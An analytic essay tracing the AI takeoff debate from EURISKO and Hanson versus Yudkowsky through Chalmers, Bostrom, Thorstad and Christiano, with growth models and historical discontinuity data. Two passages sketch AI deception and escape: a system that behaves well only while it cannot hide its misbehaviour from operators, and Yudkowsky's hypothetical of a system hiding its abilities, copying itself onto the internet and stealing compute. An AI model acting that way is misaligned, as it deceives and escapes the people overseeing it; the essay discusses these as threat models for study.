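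EURISKO could also apply its heuristics to one another. For example, it started with the rule "investigate extreme cases" and moved on to investigating cases close to the extremes. Some of its rules were about how to improve rules, and it could change those too. According to Lenat, most of the intellectual work had gone into writing the rules in a form that the program could usefully change without breaking them. Even so, he had to help it prune the results. Its improvements led to a few more and then stopped.

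Yudkowsky called EURISKO perhaps the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built, but he thought it had lacked insight. It made its changes blindly or by simple procedures, so it could not search the possible changes quickly enough. In his terms, it had a closed loop with *k* below 1, and a system with better algorithms might have got above 1.

Lenat drew a different lesson, which Hanson found plausible. In Lenat's view, AI systems learn slowly because they know so little, so researchers should stop tinkering with architecture and give them knowledge, by hand if necessary, until they can read and learn for themselves. He started the Cyc project in 1984 to do this. Lenat (1995) reported in *CYC* that a person-century of work had put about a million common-sense facts and rules into the system. If he was right, a clever new design alone could not make a system take off, because the system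 would still have to acquire all that content.

Yudkowsky, who was dismissive of Cyc, proposed replacing every English word in an AI's database with a random symbol and seeing what the AI could still do. A chess program would play just as well, but he thought Cyc would be left with little beyond some counting and simple logic. Hanson answered that conversation is a kind of action too, and that scrambling all the words a person hears and speaks would also ruin their ability to converse.

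EURISKO's failure fits both explanations. The program rewrote its own methods without causing an intelligence explosion, which rules out the crudest version of the loop claim, but one case is not enough to tell whether better algorithms or more knowledge would have made it succeed. Cyc was closer to a test of Lenat's theory, and decades of work on it did not produce a general intelligence. This is evidence against entering knowledge by hand, but systems might still need a great deal of knowledge and get it some other way.

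### Hanson's UberTool

Hanson opened the debate with an imaginary company, UberTool Corp, which has found a set of tools that are useful for improving one another. It plans to keep the improved versions to itself, use them to make still better ones, and sell almost nothing until its costs are so low that it can take over most of the world's industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. He wrote that conditions sometimes especially favour mutual improvement among a set of tools, but that such bursts of improvement usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

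Hanson's real-life example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. Few groups had a better idea of where computing was going, but the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson's explanation was that a useful tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why a single AI mind or a small team of them should do any better.

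Yudkowsky replied that a computer mouse doesn't design better mice. People still did nearly all the thinking, he argued, so *k* was well below 1, though it would have been different if every click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point. He estimated the advantage from the computer at perhaps 10%. Hanson asked whether he believed that modern office workers were only 10% more productive than those of the 1950s. Yudkowsky said that he meant only the part of the gain that goes back into making better tools.

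I think that distinction is right, and it limits the example.

Engelbart's team shows that a group can foresee the future clearly, improve its own tools and still be overtaken, but its example leaves open what would happen if the tools did the thinking.

### Whether one project can keep its gains

More broadly, Hanson thought that minds are like cities. Land in and around New York was worth about $5.5 trillion in 2002, mainly because of how the city is organised. Anyone with a theory of how to build a much better city could therefore make a fortune, but nobody has one. Cities work well because people have got a great many details right, and Hanson expected AI to improve in the same gradual way.

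He also listed conditions that affect how far one competitor can pull ahead of the rest. The gap is wider when success depends on a few crucial design choices, and when early wins make later ones easier. It is narrower when rivals can copy one another, use common standards, or buy from one another, because suppliers then share in the winner's gains. The earliest form of life seems to have wiped out every alternative, but farming and industry spread far more evenly. Hanson thought this was mainly because information leaked more easily.

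Yudkowsky thought that AI would be an exception, because AI programs with different designs cannot easily share what they have learned. In 2008 a developer could buy a database of chess games but not a ready-made understanding of chess. A system could also change its own code far more easily than it could sell the change to a system built on other principles. He doubted that anyone could build an AI with human-like ability at biology research alone, and compared this to an economy that could make toasters but not dishwashers. He therefore thought that a single general system would probably improve itself and pull ahead, rather than many specialized systems advancing through trade with one another.

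He added that even if AIs did trade improvements with each other, they could not install them in human brains, so a worldwide explosion would also leave people behind. This is a good argument that people would be unprepared, and it applies whether or not the explosion is local.

### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson based his forecast of the speed on economic history. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he estimated that the human population grew from about 10,000 to 4 million over roughly two million years of hunting and gathering, then grew about 250 times as fast once people began farming. Econlib (2008) quotes his projection for the next change in growth rate.

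| Growth mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | About 250,000 years | |
| Farming | About 900 years | About 250-fold |
| Industry | About 15 years | About 60-fold |
| Next mode, if the pattern holds | A week to a month | 60- to 250-fold |

The figures in the last row are not quite consistent. Dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives doubling times of about three weeks and three months. Even at the slower rate, the world economy would grow 16-fold in a year, so Hanson's alternative to Yudkowsky's scenario was still fast. It also had a loop, but it had no single winner.

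Two past speed-ups are a very small sample, and the early figures measure population while the latest measures economic output. Yudkowsky mainly objected that the method gave the same answer whatever the next big invention was. He thought a series of drugs that each added five IQ points might cut the economy's doubling time to something like seven years, while an AI that rewrote itself would cut it to far below a month. Hanson replied that he had meant an average over all the possibilities.

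Hanson in turn tested Yudkowsky's theory against the past. If changes to the thinking process matter most, the arrival of human culture should have raised growth far more than farming or industry did, but the three increases look similar in size. The theory also seemed to imply that writing caused the farming revolution, although few early farmers could write and their writing did little to help them grow crops. In Yudkowsky's account, farming led to writing, and the growth in useful thinking came from there.

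The underlying disagreement was about method. Hanson wanted to use only ideas that had already worked on familiar cases, such as those from the study of economic growth, because anyone can invent a theory about the distant future. Yudkowsky answered that the same history fits many theories. The steady growth in computing power might depend on the calendar, on rising investment, or on the efforts of researchers who think at a fixed speed. All three explanations fit the past, but they imply different outcomes once the researchers themselves run on the chips. He was right that past data cannot settle this, but that also leaves his own forecast with little data to support it. Yudkowsky (2013) later posed the returns on reinvested intelligence as an open question in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*.

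### The live debate, AlphaGo Zero and language models

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the same themes in person in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. They took the subject up again in 2017, after Google DeepMind released AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. LessWrong lists the two posts, Yudkowsky's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* and Hanson's reply, *What Evidence Is AlphaGo Zero Re AGI Complexity?*

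AlphaGo Zero started with the rules and no human games, and became stronger than any human player. Within Go, a good learning method made centuries of accumulated knowledge unnecessary, which favours Yudkowsky's emphasis on architecture over Lenat's emphasis on content. But a program can play millions of games of Go against itself, and the rules always determine who won. Very little other work can be practised and scored this way. There was also no recursion, because DeepMind's researchers, not the program, designed the way it learned.

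Large language models are a more mixed case. They depend on an enormous amount of human writing, as someone who shared Lenat's respect for content might have expected, but they learn from it through a general method, without anyone first entering facts by hand. One model can program, translate and answer questions about biology, which fits Yudkowsky's doubts about narrow specialists. But most leading developers use variants of one published design, the transformer, so methods have spread between rivals much as Hanson expected.

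The models of the early 2020s also improved almost entirely through researchers' work, which Yudkowsky had thought less likely. He had said in 2008 that this would count against him to some degree. The outcome he ruled out altogether was a system that its developers improve smoothly past the ablest humans without it ever setting off an intelligence explosion.

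## 2010 to 2014: Chalmers, Yudkowsky and Bostrom put the argument in formal terms

Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued mostly from analogies and historical cases. Between 2010 and 2014, David Chalmers, Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom tried to state the argument precisely enough that a critic could point to the step that fails.

### From AI to AI++

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, defined three levels of machine intelligence. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++ is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs as follows, provided that no "defeater" gets in the way:

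1. People will build AI within centuries.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades.
4. AI++ will therefore arrive within centuries.

Chalmers chose these periods to be cautious, and thought "within years" would also be reasonable for the step to AI++. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest.

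Chalmers gave two arguments for premise 1. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too.

Premise 2 requires an extendible method, meaning one that people can easily improve. Software and learning algorithms usually qualify. Having children reliably produces human-level intelligence, but it is not an extendible method. Simulating a brain more accurately would not make it cleverer, but Chalmers expected that simulated brains on fast hardware would at least help researchers find an extendible method.

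### The proportionality thesis

Premise 3 depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose humans can build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves. If the thesis holds, that machine can build one 10% more intelligent than itself, and after 49 generations intelligence has risen more than a hundredfold. The thesis only has to hold until the machines are superintelligent. But if each gain is only half the last, intelligence soon levels off, as the speed of Yudkowsky's compiler does.

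The evidence for the thesis is thin. Chalmers pointed out that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person seems relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is one example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Thorstad adds that the example concerns design ability rather than intelligence, since many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent but much worse at designing computers. Both objections seem right to the extent that one example can't support a claim about dozens of generations.

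Chalmers had a partial answer to the second objection. The argument works for any ability that helps to create systems with more of that ability, such as programming. But other abilities improve only if they depend on programming, and a brilliant programmer might be no better at waging war or making peace. Chalmers also noted that the process could in principle start from a system far below human level, as Yudkowsky's seed AI would, though he did not find it obvious that any such system exists.

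In a 2012 reply to 26 commentaries on the article, Chalmers retold a parallel that a teacher had suggested at a talk in Berkeley. It starts with a superteacher, who is better at teaching than any existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects this to happen. Two likely reasons are that a teacher who is 10% better doesn't produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and that human brains can learn only so much. AI design may well be different, but Good's original argument has the same form, so its form alone doesn't show that an intelligence explosion would follow.

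Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had concentrated on the proportionality thesis, because he thought his argument might largely depend on it. His fallback was that even if machines could never think much better than people, they could think faster and there could be more of them. A being that did in one second what hundreds of Manhattan Project scientists did in five years would be far beyond us.

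Speed also determines how long the 49 generations would take, which the proportionality thesis does not specify. Chalmers imagined each machine taking two years of its own time to build a successor that is 10% more intelligent and twice as fast. As in Solomonoff's series, each generation then takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many fit into four years. If the halving continued, the 49th would take about a fifth of a microsecond. If no generation could take less than a month, all 49 would take about seven and a half years.

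### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In his 2013 report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky asked what return a mind gets from using its thinking to become better at thinking. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he worked, presented this as an open research problem in *"Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" Released* (2013). Several people had written formulas for sharp economic or technological speed-ups, but very few had tried to do the same for Good's argument.

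The distinction affects how historical trends can be used. *Response to Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a critical blog post, quotes the report's account of Yudkowsky's first meeting with the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil had a graph of Moore's law, the regular doubling in the number of transistors on a chip. It showed $1,000 computers matching one human brain, then a thousand, then a billion, all on the same trend line. Yudkowsky asked why the trend would stay the same after computers had overtaken the people designing them.

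The report draws on the evolution of the human brain, Moore's law and the progress of chess programs, among other cases. In 2008 Yudkowsky had used the growth of our ancestors' brains as evidence against diminishing returns, but by 2013 he interpreted it more carefully. Large brains have drawbacks, so natural selection favours a bigger one only if it helps its owner leave more descendants. If extra brain tissue had become less useful as brains grew, the growth should have stopped. It continued, which suggests that the benefit of each addition was rising, presumably because the brain's wiring was improving as well.

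The fossils are evidence about how brain size affects reproduction, and Yudkowsky warned against treating them as a direct measure of how much intelligence a bigger brain adds. Early humans also didn't design their successors' brains, so there was no reinvestment, and we can't use the fossils to estimate the return on deliberate self-improvement.

Yudkowsky proposed that both sides write down their assumed curves for return on investment and state which historical observations would prove those curves wrong. The report did not settle on a curve, so it is better evidence that the question was open than that an explosion was likely.

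### Bostrom's equation

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom divided takeoffs into slow ones lasting decades or centuries, moderate ones lasting months or years, and fast ones lasting minutes, hours or days. His equation for the speed was:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of effort, weighted by quality, that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort each further unit of intelligence requires.

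Suppose that a system does all the work of improving itself, so that optimisation power equals its intelligence, *I*. Let *I* start at 1 and measure time, *t*, in years. Recalcitrance, *R*, starts at 2 in each of these cases:

- If *R* stays at 2, then d*I*/d*t* = *I*/2, and *I* = *e*^(*t*/2). Growth is exponential.
- If *R* falls as intelligence rises, so that *R* = 2/*I*, then d*I*/d*t* = *I*²/2, and *I* = 2/(2 − *t*). Intelligence becomes infinite after two years.
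- If *R* rises in proportion to intelligence, so that *R* = 2*I*, then d*I*/d*t* = ½, and *I* = 1 + *t*/2. Growth is a straight line.

| Intelligence reaches | Constant recalcitrance | Falling recalcitrance | Rising recalcitrance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 years | 1 year | 2 years |
| 10 | 4.6 years | 1.8 years | 18 years |
| 100 | 9.2 years | 1.98 years | 198 years |
| 1,000 | 13.8 years | 1.998 years | 1,998 years |

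All three systems improve at the same rate at first, but one becomes a thousand times as intelligent in two years, while another takes two thousand years. Being hard to improve isn't enough to keep a system's growth steady. A commenter on *Don't Fear the Reaper*, a critique of Bostrom, pointed out that recalcitrance would have to keep rising, at least linearly with intelligence, to rule out an explosion. A gentler rise would still slow growth a great deal. If recalcitrance rose with the square root of intelligence, a thousandfold increase would take about 122 years.

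In Bostrom's example of runaway growth, people outside the system put in constant effort, which by itself would double the system's capacity every 18 months. The system initially contributes as much effort as they do, and its contribution grows with its capacity. That capacity doubles in seven and a half months, reaches ten times its starting level after about fifteen and a half, and becomes infinite at 18. It grows from 100 to 1,000 times its starting level in about the last week.

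MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* quotes Bostrom as saying that the equations are "intended for illustration only" and that physical limits would end the growth before it became infinite. By his own definitions, the example is a moderate takeoff rather than a fast one.

### What Bostrom added to the equation

The equation is true by definition, because some value of recalcitrance will always make the two sides equal. It therefore can't show that a takeoff will be fast. *Superintelligence 6*, a guide for an online reading group on the book, distinguishes the equation from the assumptions needed to reach that conclusion. Progress must stay quick until the crossover, Bostrom's term for the point at which the system does most of the work of improving itself. The crossover must also be close to human level, unless progress is explosive without it, and recalcitrance must not rise much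 afterwards.

Even a very useful system may be far from the crossover. The guide's example is Google making its search engine 10% faster. If employees spend 0.5% of their working time searching, the improvement saves 0.05% of their time, so the company makes its next improvement only 1.0005 times as fast. To get close to the crossover, Google would have to improve nearly everything its employees do by a similar amount.

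Bostrom expected optimisation power to rise before the crossover as well, because human-level AI would attract interest and investment. This is plausible, but more money doesn't always bring faster progress. The guide compared government funding for renewable energy, which rose steeply around 1980, with several measures of the technology's progress, and found surprisingly little relationship between them.

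His reasons for expecting low recalcitrance were more specific:

- **Unused hardware.** If the first human-level system runs on modest hardware, its owners could simply buy far more.
- **Readable content.** A system that has just learned to read well could quickly absorb the internet or a large library.
- **One missing insight.** Everything else might be in place when somebody finds the last idea.
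- **A change of leader.** One approach might be well behind another but improving much faster. If the leading approach improves by 5% a year and a rival with a hundredth of its ability doubles every year, the rival overtakes it after about seven years, and progress at the frontier suddenly jumps from 5% a year to 100%.

The first two are one-off gains, which could improve a system abruptly but wouldn't keep improving it. A participant in the reading group also asked why developers would not have used them already. If a system that reads quickly benefits from the internet, developers would presumably have given its less capable predecessors access too. That is roughly what happened with large language models, which learned from huge amounts of online text well before they could do most human work. Another participant replied that weaker systems might be unable to read at all, but acknowledged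 that the sudden ability to read would then need its own explanation.

The third and fourth reasons better support the idea of a surprise. A missing insight is hard to foresee, and people who watch only the leading approach will not notice another about to overtake it. But neither reason shows that AI is in the situation it describes. Any difficult project might be one idea away from success, though few large ones are. Developers can watch the second-best approach as well as the leading one.

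### A takeoff that nobody notices

Bostrom wrote that in a fast takeoff "Nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost." If the takeoff lasts an afternoon, governments can't respond in time. But takeoff in Bostrom's sense begins at human level, and a human-level machine is already unusual. For nobody to notice, the rise to human level must also be hidden or extremely quick, and the equation doesn't cover that period.

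There is much more to notice in the 18-month example, because the system reaches ten times its starting level with about two and a half months left. The developers would know that something extraordinary was happening, but an observer who extrapolated in a straight line would still badly underestimate the system's later progress.

Bostrom also argued that in a fast or moderate takeoff one project would probably get ahead of all others and could then control the world. The equation can't establish this either, because it describes only one system. In his review of the book, Hanson again doubted that a single project could quickly match the ability of everyone else.

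### Do ideas get harder to find?

Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that AI could reach roughly human level, but attacks the growth assumptions. Thorstad called them "scientifically implausible" in the abstract of the paper's 2022 version, but "undersupported" in the published version. The later wording fits the argument better, since Thorstad mainly shows that Chalmers and Bostrom had not justified their assumptions.

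One of his main objections is that people find the easy ideas first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount led to fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to keep Moore's law going rose 18-fold. Replacing human researchers with machines would not make the remaining ideas easier to find.

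The figure for Moore's law matters because Bostrom had used the same trend to argue for falling recalcitrance. If constant effort doubles a system's capacity every 18 months, each doubling adds twice as much as the last for the same work. Thorstad replies that the effort was not constant. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* likewise suggests that the steady fall in computing costs reflects growing effort, and calls the case for falling recalcitrance ambiguous.

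But correcting for this changes Bostrom's result less than Thorstad suggests. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies the number of transistors by about three million. If the effort rose only 18-fold, the effort per added transistor still fell enormously, and each doubling took about 14% more effort than the one before. If the researchers had been programs running on those chips, each doubling would also have doubled the workforce, and the next doubling would have taken only about 57% as long. Ord notes more generally that growth can accelerate even as ideas get harder to find, if the supply of research labour grows quickly enough.

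Thorstad therefore has to rely on another of his objections, that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, weather prediction and several other fields, exponential increases in computing power have produced roughly linear gains in performance. If the number of transistors measured intelligence, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022.

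Part of this depends on the choice of scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, as Ord points out, so a steady gain in rating points means an exponential gain in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Chalmers had conceded that if the argument works on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. The loop depends on how much more research a system does when its computing power doubles. If research output rises only with the logarithm of computing power, the loop can't produce even exponential growth in chips. But twice the hardware can run twice as many copies of a system, so output should rise faster than logarithmically unless the copies duplicate one another's work or have to wait for the same experiments.

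### Bottlenecks and physical limits

Waiting for experiments is one bottleneck. Thorstad notes that if nine-tenths of a process can become faster and the rest can't, the whole process can never run more than ten times as fast. Better hardware needs mines, factories and power stations, and nobody can make all of these thousands of times more efficient overnight. This is a strong argument against a takeoff in hours or days that depends on new hardware, but a much weaker one against a takeoff over a year or two, since research running ten times as fast would still produce a decade of progress every year.

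Physical limits eventually stop any kind of growth. Thorstad gives the example of a 1960 forecast that fitted the accelerating growth of the world population well, but predicted an infinite population in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the United Nations now expects the population to level off at around 11 billion. The best transistors are already only about ten atoms wide, which leaves little room to shrink them further.

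These examples rule out infinite growth, which Chalmers and Bostrom did not expect either. The disagreement is about how far intelligence can rise above the human level. Chalmers thought it would be surprising if evolution had stopped near the maximum. That seems reasonable, but it is an argument about what is possible, and the limits of a particular chip technology, learning method or supply of data could stall progress much earlier. Early measurements would not settle this, because a system's returns could be excellent for several generations and then collapse, or start poorly and improve.

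Thorstad also argues that anyone predicting such extreme growth needs correspondingly strong evidence. That standard is fair for AI++, which must exceed the best humans by as much as those humans exceed mice. He acknowledges that diminishing returns may not seriously hinder research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond what people already know. A system could fall far short of AI++ and still do a century of research in a few years. Thorstad replies that slower and smaller gains would give rivals time to compete and society time to react, so anyone who expects a catastrophe without an explosion has to explain how it would happen.

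## 2018 to 2021: the case for a gradual takeoff and Yudkowsky's answer

Thorstad doubts that machine intelligence would grow explosively at all. Paul Christiano expected that it would, but thought weaker AI systems would transform the world first. He set out this view in a 2018 essay, "Takeoff speeds", and became the best-known defender of the gradualism that Hanson had argued for in 2008. One day in September 2021, Yudkowsky replied to the essay section by section, and that evening he and Christiano argued about it for two hours in an online chat. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) made the whole exchange public.

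### A four-year doubling before a one-year doubling

By Christiano's definition, takeoff is gradual if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He also expected an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling, and so on. This invented economy meets the definition:

| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year | Output at the end (start = 1) |
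|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1 to 8 | 8 years | 9% | 2 |
| Years 9 to 12 | 4 years | 19% | 4 |
| Years 13 and 14 | 2 years | 41% | 8 |
| Year 15 | 1 year | 100% | 16 |

Output grows 16-fold in 15 years, which would take about 94 years at 3% a year. The definition even allows four years of 19% growth followed directly by a one-year doubling, so output quadruples in five years.

The definition is about economic growth, so once the economy had doubled in four years, an AI system could go from human level to superintelligence in a week and the takeoff would still count as gradual. The definition also fits Yudkowsky's expectations badly. Christiano described the fast view as growth jumping from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. Yudkowsky answered that he expected growth of about 5% a year until everyone suddenly died, with no year of 3,000% growth. He was still willing to argue that no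 four-year doubling would come first.

Slumps complicate the definition too. For the research group AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo searched economic history for cases where output doubled over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. In one candidate, output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 but had not doubled in the 1,200 years before. The case narrowly failed to qualify because output had doubled over an earlier 1,200-year period, ending in 1200. Output fell between 1100 and 1300, so some of the later growth was probably recovery.

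### A slightly worse system comes first

Christiano's central argument is that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build one that is slightly worse. The slightly worse AI would already transform the world, producing almost as much growth and military power as the better one would. So when superintelligence arrived, people would already be living with very powerful AI, and many of them would be alarmed.

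He also gave a financial version of the argument. Suppose a company could raise enough money to train an AI that can take over the world. Six months earlier, half as much money would probably have bought an AI that could "merely radically transform the world", and its owner would have made enormous profits in those six months. Somebody would almost certainly have taken that opportunity. If so, the first superintelligence would not surprise the industry, and its developers would have close rivals. The argument therefore counts against surprise and locality, but not against the self-improvement loop, which Christiano accepted.

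Yudkowsky accepted the first step and rejected the second. He argued that a precursor with 95% of the technology often has much less than 10% of the effect. For example, no earlier company with most of Jeff Bezos's ideas has a tenth of Amazon's market value, and a year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with most of its ideas was handling a tenth as many transactions. These examples are weaker than they look, because shoppers and traders gather where others already are. A slightly worse shop can be useful until a better one opens and takes nearly all its customers.

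His example of concealment is stronger. An AI that can hide only 95% of what it is doing has good reason to behave well, because its operators would catch it misbehaving. Once it can hide everything, that reason disappears, so a small improvement in ability would completely change its behaviour. The weaker system's good behaviour would have misled its operators.

Yudkowsky also doubted that weaker systems would raise economic output much, because he thought most delays were legal and administrative. Researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, but selling it took years. AI might be able to drive cars long before regulators allowed it. Christiano replied that there was plenty of room to improve factories, solar panels, robots, chips and mining equipment, and that the whole world was unlikely to forbid it. If Yudkowsky is right about regulation, the four-year doubling might never happen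 even if AI's abilities rise smoothly. Slow economic growth would then be weak evidence that those abilities will jump.

### The leap from chimpanzee to human

Christiano thought the best argument for a fast takeoff was the comparison between chimpanzees and humans. Their brains are mostly alike, but only humans build nuclear power plants. If AI developed like this, a system just short of human level would be nearly useless, so nobody would earn years of profit from it.

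He replied that evolution did not select chimpanzees for doing science or designing technology. Simple changes might have made them far better at both, but natural selection would have favored those changes only if they helped chimpanzees have more offspring. AI developers want their systems to be useful, so they would make such changes as soon as they could. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the debate, compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products for years without a sales department. Sales would soar as soon as it opened one, but a company that cared about profit would have done so at the start.

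Yudkowsky answered that this explains why evolution took so long, but not why such a small change had such a large effect. Only a modest number of genes can separate humans from their ape ancestors, yet brains that evolved for chipping flint and outwitting other humans were good enough for nuclear physics. So in at least one possible design, a small addition brings ability in a huge range of subjects, and AI researchers could come across it too.

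Both of them have a point. The human case shows that a jump in generality is possible, but it is little evidence of how often people looking for useful intermediate designs would miss them. Alexander roughly calculates that the seven million years between chimpanzees and humans are the same fraction of the 500 million years since the Cambrian period as about one year is of the history of AI. He rightly calls the comparison forced, but it is a reminder that a transition with many intermediate steps can still be short.

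### The missing insight

One argument for a sudden takeoff is that AI may lack one crucial idea, and whoever finds it will leap ahead. Christiano replied that this had seldom happened with other technologies, and that past applications of AI had depended little on single key insights. He asked for examples, and Yudkowsky offered nuclear fission, the Wright brothers' wind tunnel, the transformer and AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind program for predicting the shapes of proteins, whose accuracy had shocked specialists.

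A related idea is that a system above some threshold of universality can learn to do anything, given enough time. Christiano argued that if universality were so valuable, designers would accept a slow or expensive system to get it early. The first universal AI would then be weak, probably less capable than a human.

Yudkowsky thought this very plausible, but he objected that once the weak system existed, its developers could give it a hundred times as much compute. Christiano had not shown that the system would still take years to become dangerous after that. It might also start with abilities that early humans lacked, such as writing code and doing exact arithmetic. The objection is good, but it depends on the developers having a hundredfold increase to spare. If they had already spent nearly all they could afford, as Christiano expected, they would have to wait for cheaper chips or more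 money.

### Before great self-improvement, mediocre self-improvement

Christiano applied the same argument to the self-improvement loop. He argued that before there is an AI that is great at improving itself, there will be one that is mediocre at it, and before that, one that is slightly useful. Yudkowsky objected that feedback does not work this way. He returned to Fermi's reactor, where a tiny increase in the multiplication factor, from 0.999 to 1.001, turns a reaction that dies out into one that keeps growing.

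This comparison is flawed because human researchers keep making discoveries, so progress in AI doesn't die out when AI contributes little to it. Alexander similarly argues that nothing in AI research corresponds to neutrons disappearing, so any system that can keep finding improvements is in some sense above the threshold, and that what matters is how long each improvement takes.

In the chat, Christiano suggested looking at when AI's contribution to research overtakes that of humans. Suppose that humans contribute one unit of progress a year throughout, while AI starts at one-eighth of a unit and doubles its contribution every year:

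| Year | Human contribution | AI contribution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.125 | 1.125 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

Research speeds up sharply after year 3, but anyone keeping track would have had years of warning. If AI's contribution doubled every week instead, the same rise from an eighth to equality would take three weeks. The amount of warning depends on how quickly AI is becoming more useful when it catches up. Christiano guessed that AI's usefulness would double in about a year, since he expected progress at that point to resemble earlier progress. Yudkowsky was not convinced that anyone could measure the speed of AI progress at all.

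Christiano's gradual path could still become extremely fast. He suggested that once AI had doubled the speed of AI research, the speed might double again in six months and then again in three. If each doubling takes half as long as the last, research goes from twice its original speed to 64 times in less than a year. This fits poorly with his definition of a gradual takeoff, which requires the economy to complete a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling. Either AI would have to transform the economy well before it doubled the speed of AI research, or factories and construction would have to lag years behind the software. Both are possible, but a company could also automate its own research before it automates everyone else's work.

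By this time, the fast takeoff that Yudkowsky sketched was only partly accidental. In his sketch, a company uses an AI system internally to help build smaller ones. The company then sets the next generation of the system to work on itself, and the result is much better at building AI. The excited staff give it ten times the compute while they debate whether to warn an outsider, and they decide not to warn anyone. The system then becomes deeply general, realises that it should hide its abilities, copies itself onto the internet, steals more computing power and becomes superintelligent.

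Yudkowsky stressed that this scenario was only one possibility. In this scenario, the staff start the self-improvement deliberately and can see it working, but they don't notice that the system has begun to deceive them. He also wrote that he had never expected AGI to be a side effect of other work, because it is easier to build on purpose than by accident.

### How often has technology jumped?

Christiano's argument would be stronger if technologies rarely jumped. AI Impacts tested this by studying 37 historical trends. Grace reported in 2020 that the group had found 63 events that put a technology at least ten years ahead of its trend. Of these, 15 were clear cases, ten of them more than a century ahead and five between ten and a hundred years ahead. In the other 48, the earlier trend was too uncertain to make the jump remarkable. Some events broke several records at once, so AI Impacts'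 *Discontinuous progress investigation* counts 88 jumps, including 39 of a century or more.

| Event with a clear jump of over 100 years | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, 2650 BC | Height of tallest structure | From about 13 to 62.5 metres |
| *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Ship size | About five times as heavy as any earlier ship |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Time to send a short message | From over a week to hours |
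| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Time to send a short message | An even larger jump, after the first cable had failed |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | About four times as fast as the best liner |
| George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | Far longer than earlier spans, using a new theory of design |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | From about 2 to 4,500 times that of TNT |
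| Paris Gun, First World War | Altitude reached | From about 1 mile to 25 miles |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon | Moscow to New York in 24 minutes instead of 14 hours |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | From around 30 to over 90 kelvin |

Several of these jumps mattered much less than their size suggests. The *Great Eastern* never filled its holds. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for any message longer than about 1,400 words. The cable also worked for only about a month. The Paris Gun was inaccurate and fired a small shell, and earlier engineers may not have wanted to sacrifice so much for range.

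Transatlantic flight is a better example of how gradual progress can cause a real jump. In 1903 the Wright brothers' first aeroplane, the Wright Flyer, could travel at about 30 miles an hour. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. But aeroplanes could not fly that far until 1919, by which time they were much faster. Their speed and range had both improved gradually, but the speed record for crossing the Atlantic jumped when their range passed about 1,600 miles.

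Dividing ten by 37 would greatly overestimate how often technology jumps, because AI Impacts (2019) followed no formal procedure for choosing trends and deliberately looked for likely discontinuities. *A prior for technological discontinuities* tried to correct for this with a separate list of 50 technologies, 12 of which seemed to have had big discontinuities. If closer study confirmed a third of those, four of the 50, or 8%, would have a large and robust discontinuity, though according to the post even this may be too high.

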